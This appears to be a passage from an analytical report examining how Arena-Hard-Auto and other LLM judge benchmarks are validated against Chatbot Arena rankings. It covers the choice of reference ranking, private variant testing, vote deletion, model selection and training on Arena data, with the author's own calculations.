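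Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.93 for accuracy and −0.59 to 0.73 for agreement. Accuracy predicts little without the Athene models, which some of the paper's authors also helped to develop. It is still the best of the five metrics in both columns, so its lead is less fragile than the size of its correlation. Voting was blind, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the Athene models' success.

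Frick and colleagues predicted the ratings better when they divided the votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and judged each reward model mainly by its weaker categories instead of its average. The correlation between accuracy and the ratings then rose to as much as 0.80. They argue this is because a model in training will exploit any area where its reward model is inaccurate. They tested only one starting model and one training method, and warn that methods which generate new answers during training may need different metrics.

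These results count against using agreement or the Brier score to choose a judge whose individual verdicts will serve as training data. Yorke's reruns also support this conclusion, since a judge can give nearly the same total twice while changing its verdict on a fifth of the prompts. The results don't count against using the two metrics to validate a leaderboard, which is what LMSYS designed them for.

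## How the human ranking and the choice of models shape the scores

Most of the tests so far changed the prompts or the judge and kept the human ranking fixed. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* also includes an experiment that changes the human ranking and keeps Arena-Hard-Auto's scores fixed. Agreement with confidence and the Brier score both use a Chatbot Arena leaderboard as the ground truth, and by mid-2024 there was more than one such leaderboard.

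### The same verdicts against different rankings

Chatbot Arena publishes separate rankings for subsets of its votes. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) announced the one for hard prompts in May 2024. Benchmarks can also be compared with a style-controlled ranking, which estimates each model's strength after adjusting for the length and formatting of its answers. Arena-Hard-Auto scored as follows against each ranking.

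| Reference ranking | Agreement, June 2024 | Agreement, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| English, all prompts | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| English, hard prompts | 92.0% | 98.6% |
| Style-controlled | – | 94.4% |
| Style-controlled, with a style-controlled benchmark | – | 98.6% |

The benchmark's Brier score is 0.069 against the human ranking on all prompts and 0.055 against the human ranking on hard prompts. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from differences between the two rankings. Summed over 190 pairs of models, the squared error falls by 2.7, about as much as if three near-certain forecasts changed from wrong to right (own calculation). Changing the human ranking made nearly three times as much difference to the score as replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini as the judge.

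The better match makes sense, because Arena-Hard-Auto consists of hard prompts. LMSYS had announced in April that it would repeat the comparison with votes on prompts more like the benchmark's own. The new comparison is a fair test of the judge, since people and the judge now face similar questions. It is a weaker test of the prompts, because LMSYS selected the hard-prompt votes with a method similar to the one used to build the benchmark. It therefore can't show whether those prompts represent what people in general want from a chatbot.

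All three benchmarks score higher against the style-controlled ranking than against the October ranking on all prompts. AlpacaEval rises from 82.5% to 83.8% and MT-Bench from 26.6% to 30.3%. These gains may come from a smaller denominator, the number of pairs the human ranking separates, rather than from judges caring less about style than voters do. By the earlier reconstruction, the style-controlled ranking separates 142 pairs and the October ranking 154 or 143. As a share of all 190 pairs, Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement is 70.5% with style control and either 73.7% or 68.4% without it (own calculation), so it isn't clear that the match improved.

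The rise from 94.4% to 98.6% in the last two rows is better evidence, because the reference stays fixed and only the benchmark's scores change. The net count of correctly ordered pairs rises from 134 to 140, although the benchmark separates one fewer pair. Removing the credit for style seems to have corrected the order of a few pairs, perhaps as few as three.

### What the 98.6% establishes

The paper does not explain why agreement on hard prompts rose from 92.0% to 98.6% between June and October. If the reference separates more than 100 of the 190 pairs, a score of 98.6% is possible only if it separates 138 to 148 pairs and the benchmark's total is two below the maximum, through either one confident error or two undecided pairs. If the reference separates about that many pairs or slightly more, a score of 92.0% means a total 11 to 14 below the maximum (own calculation).

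The other measures hardly changed. The Brier score is 0.055 in both versions, and the Spearman correlation rose from 96.4% to 96.7%. One possible explanation is that the October reference separates fewer pairs. For example, the benchmark's net count could have gone from 150 out of 163 to 139 out of 141, but then the 22 pairs that dropped out would have to account for 11 of the 13 points it had lost. This could happen, because the closest pairs drop out first and are also the ones a benchmark is most likely to miss, but it would take some luck. A copying error is another possibility, since 98.6% is also the result of the style-controlled comparison.

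The October abstract calls the 98.6% a "correlation", but in the body of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* it is an agreement with confidence. It is still a strong result, because the benchmark confidently misordered at most one of the pairs that voters clearly separated on hard prompts. The figure doesn't cover the 42 to 52 pairs that those voters left undecided, or any model outside the original 20. It is also the highest of several figures for the same benchmark, and the abstract doesn't mention that a different human ranking gives 90.9%.

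*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) takes Arena-Hard's "exceptionally high correlation (98.6%)" with Chatbot Arena at face value and uses the benchmark as a stand-in for human votes. The paper is also the most detailed critique of Chatbot Arena, so it is relevant to every score in the table above.

### Private testing and selective disclosure

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million Chatbot Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Their main complaint is that some providers could test many unreleased variants of a model on the site and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and they disclose this.

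Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates it, even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the best of N is too high on average by

bias = cₙ · σ

where cₙ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

How much this matters depends on σ, the spread between variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 Elo points from ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in its main text. By the formula, the first gain would require a σ of 65 points and the second a σ of 27 (own calculation). Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and that its own simulation gives about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible, because with 3,000 votes against evenly matched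 opponents and no ties, σ is about 6.3 points and the bias for 50 variants is about 14, and ties would reduce the bias (own calculation).

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena's figure is for identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck, and that kind of bias fades as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also include variants that differ in more than luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on their simulation, argues that choosing the better of two different models is part of a benchmark's job. Simon Willison objected on his blog that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

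Real differences between variants can be the larger problem for validating a chat benchmark. A provider that picks the variant Arena voters like best gets a model that suits those voters in particular. If a benchmark then ranks that model lower, the benchmark's agreement and Brier score get worse, even though its ranking may better predict how other people would rate the model.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same image-reading model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models in between. Arena pointed out that the intervals overlap. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors (own calculation). Agreement with confidence would correctly count the two copies as undecided, but the Brier score would count one as better because it codes even a near-tie as 0 or 1.

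None of this shows that the April 2024 reference was badly distorted. The count of private variants comes from January to March 2025, nearly a year later. Arena says its policy on unreleased models dates from 1 March 2024, so private testing may have affected the April ranking, but nobody has estimated how much.

### Unequal votes and retired models

Chatbot Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

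Unequal sampling affects which pairs count towards agreement. With 3,000 votes on each model, two models' confidence intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 25 Elo points, and with 30,000 votes each, at about 8 (own calculation, for evenly matched opponents without ties). Close pairs of models with many votes therefore enter the average when equally close pairs with few votes don't, so ordering the big companies' models well raises a judge's score more than ordering the others well.

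The two sides also disagree about how much data open models receive. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. But the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Open-weight models, whose parameters are public but whose training data may not be, receive another 29.7%. The total is 38.6% (own arithmetic), so most of this disagreement is about what counts as open.

A retired model keeps its Chatbot Arena rating from old votes while the prompts change. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the Arena had almost stopped showing, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. They simulated the effect of retirement with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. If D retires while nearly all prompts are of the first kind, B is rated far above D. If 70% of later prompts are of the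 second kind, D would win 59% of new battles (own arithmetic). A benchmark built from recent prompts would then be right to rank D higher, but would lose a point of agreement for doing so.

The validation study used the English-only ranking, which avoids one of the largest changes in Chatbot Arena's prompts: the share in other languages grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A shift towards mathematics and programming would still affect the ranking, as would the makeup of the voters, who include many developers according to Singh and colleagues. One released set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions that mention *Star Trek* but none that mention Chaucer.

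### Removing a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that removing a few carefully chosen votes can reorder the top models on Chatbot Arena. By a rough calculation, deleting one win lowers the rating of a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents by about 0.12 points. If that model leads another by one point, nine deletions are enough to reverse their order, or five if the deleted votes come from battles between the two (own calculation).

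When two models' confidence intervals overlap, their order is unreliable, and agreement with confidence ignores the pair. If the models have 3,000 votes each and their intervals just fail to overlap, reversing their order would take the deletion of more than 200 votes. Deleting a few votes can still make the intervals overlap, which removes the pair from the average, but it can't reverse a confident order.

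The Brier score is more sensitive to near-ties in the human ranking because it needs an outcome for every pair. If a few votes reversed a near-tie that the benchmark had forecast with near certainty, the average over 190 pairs would change by about 0.005, which is as large as the gap between the scores with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini as judges. If the benchmark had been unsure about that pair, the change would be much smaller.

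### Intervals and rank spreads

Since 2024, Arena has switched from a bootstrap to a formula for calculating its intervals, and it now shows a rank spread beside each rank. The formula always gives the same interval for the same data, so pairs near the threshold no longer change status when the calculation is rerun.

The spreads contain the same information as the reference's separability. Suppose a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst possible rank follows in the same way from the models below. Each undecided pair then adds one position to the spreads of both its models. For n models with separability S, the average distance between best and worst rank is (own derivation)

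average spread = (n − 1)(1 − S)

The April 2024 reference, which has a separability of 85.8%, would have an average spread of 2.7 positions. The style-controlled reference, which leaves 48 pairs undecided, would have an average spread of 4.8 positions.

Widening or narrowing the reference intervals would move the two versions of agreement in opposite directions. Suppose wider intervals remove 20 of 165 separated pairs, and the benchmark had ordered ten of those 20 correctly and left the other ten undecided. The benchmark's net count falls from 147 to 137. Agreement rises from 89.1% to 94.5% under the blog post's definition, because only 145 pairs remain in the average, but falls from 77.4% to 72.1% under the paper's definition (own example). The Brier score stays the same, because it uses only the order of the reference strengths.

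A validation study needs to record which version of the leaderboard it used. This has become easier because LMArena (2025) states in its leaderboard policy that it logs all changes of method from September 2025 onwards. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it also promised that if a provider tested more than ten variants of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. A validation study could leave provisional models out of its reference ranking as a simple precaution.

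### Twenty models with many easy pairs

The choice of models affects all three metrics, and many of the 190 model pairs in the validation study had a clear order from the start. The table sorts the pairs by how far apart the two models are on LMSYS's April 2024 leaderboard. This report's counts are based on the printed intervals and use the leaderboard's GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 for the 0314 version in the list of models.

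| Places apart | Pairs | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| 2 | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 3 | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| 4 or 5 | 31 | 28 (90%) |
| 6 or more | 105 | 105 (100%) |

The benchmark separates every pair of models that are at least six places apart, and these make up more than half of all pairs. It separates about one in three pairs of neighbours.

Keeping only the 19 neighbouring pairs changes the other metrics too, because these pairs are harder to order, even though the benchmark is the same. If voters separated all 19, agreement could not exceed 37%, even if all seven of the benchmark's confident orders were right. One confident error in place of a correct order would lower agreement by 10.5 percentage points instead of 1.1. The Brier score would also be worse. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the expected score would be 0.019 over all pairs but 0.10 over neighbours.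 Even if every printed order were right, the score over neighbours would be 0.062, close to the 0.069 that Arena-Hard-Auto scored over all pairs (own calculations).

A study of ten models can get very different separability scores for the same benchmark depending on which ten it includes, even when the choice is honest. Taking every second model from the list, starting at the top, gives a separability of 91%, while taking the ten from 5th to 14th place gives 58% (own count).

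*Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (Perlitz et al., 2024) found more generally that the choice of models and reference benchmark can change how well two benchmarks appear to agree. It would therefore be sensible to publish results on the three metrics for several groups of models, including one of close competitors, and for more than one human ranking.

Voters also find it hard to rank closely matched models. The nine models that Frick and colleagues trained with different reward models spanned only 44 Elo points, with intervals of about ±10. If the models were evenly spaced, the votes would separate only 15 of the 36 pairs. Separating neighbours would require intervals narrower than ±2.75, which would take about 13 times as many votes, or about 160,000 instead of 12,190 (own calculation). A developer who wants to validate a benchmark on checkpoints from one training run would need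 a similar number of votes. This is probably why nobody has validated Arena-Hard-Auto for comparing such checkpoints, the use that Li and colleagues gave as a reason for measuring separability.

### Choosing prompts and judges by the metrics

The metrics can also be misleading if a team uses them to design a benchmark and then reports them for the same models. LMSYS compared GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges on the 20 models and led with GPT-4-Turbo's results, which were better. It later recommended combining GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini, based on the same models. To check that its quality criteria pick out useful prompts, LMSYS looked at win rates between pairs such as GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat, which are also among the 20.

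Choosing the best of a few judges probably inflates its agreement score only slightly. If four judges were equally good and chance moved each one's agreement by two points, the best would score about two points too high on average (own calculation). That could explain half of GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Gemini, but very little of its 22-point lead over Claude.

Choosing individual prompts by their results would be far more dangerous. If a judge flipped a coin for every verdict on a pool of 10,000 prompts, some models would win and others lose on each prompt by chance. A designer could then keep the 500 prompts whose verdicts happened to match the human ranking best. On those prompts, the top model would win about 86% of its comparisons and the bottom one 14%. The benchmark would separate roughly 85% of the pairs, practically all in the right order (own calculation for 19 evenly ranked models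 besides the baseline). Its agreement with confidence would be excellent, but the judge's verdicts on a new model would still be random.

A high score on known models proves little if the designer was free to search for prompts and judge instructions that produce it. LMSYS instead selected its prompts by topic and quality criteria, before looking at how the 20 models answered them, and its WildChat test used prompts from another source. Automated searches over prompts and judge instructions are easy to run, so later benchmarks may be more exposed to this problem than the original was.

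### Training on Arena data

Model developers can raise a benchmark score too. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
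| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative improvement that Arena disputed. In absolute terms, the gain is 26.4 percentage points, most of it from the first 30% of Arena data. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena-like prompts.

MMLU is not the best check on this, because a model can get better at answering open-ended requests without knowing more facts. The experiment had no votes on the three models, so it could not show whether people also preferred the ones with more Arena data. It also used a different judge and baseline from the validation study, so the cited 98.6% does not strictly apply to it.

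The training data may well include prompts similar to the benchmark's. Of the prompts Cohere received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with access to such prompts can prepare a model for future Chatbot Arena questions as well as for Arena-Hard. The model's scores on both could then rise, and agreement between them would stay high even if the model had improved at little else.

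If a model's benchmark score rose while voters' opinion of it stayed the same, the metrics would worsen, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the score of one of the weaker models in the validation study rose this way from 23.5 to 49.9. The benchmark would then rank it above Mistral Medium, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4-0613 with confidence, and its interval would overlap with Claude 3 Sonnet's. If voters clearly preferred all five, agreement would fall by about five points and the Brier score would rise by about 0.026 (own calculation, ignoring the models near its old position). That rise would erase Arena-Hard-Auto's lead over MT-Bench on the Brier score, but a benchmark with 85% agreement would still look sound despite being badly wrong about one model.

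### A test on new models

A held-out test would avoid most of these problems. LMArena, or anyone else, would first fix the prompts, judge, baseline and scoring code, and specify which human ranking to use and from what date. Only models released after these choices were made would count. The results would include how many pairs of models voters separate and how many of those pairs the benchmark orders correctly, orders wrongly or leaves unordered, with separate figures for neighbouring models. Repeating the analysis with each company's models left out in turn would show whether the result depends on a single family.

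Neither version of Arena-Hard-Auto appears to have been tested on held-out models. The closest comparison is by Raju and colleagues, who chose their own ten models and found 75.5% agreement for Arena-Hard-Auto. That is well below 89.1%, but ten models are few, and the two pools may differ in how many close pairs they contain. Kargi and Salinas did use held-out models, but they tested only their own rating method.

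Version 0.1 would now be a poor candidate, because most current models would beat its baseline, GPT-4-0314, on nearly every prompt and their scores would cluster near 100. Version 2.0, which uses o3-mini as its baseline, would be more informative, at least for models that aren't much stronger than o3-mini. The human votes already exist, and at the 2024 price of $25 per model, judging 20 new models would cost about $500 (own arithmetic).
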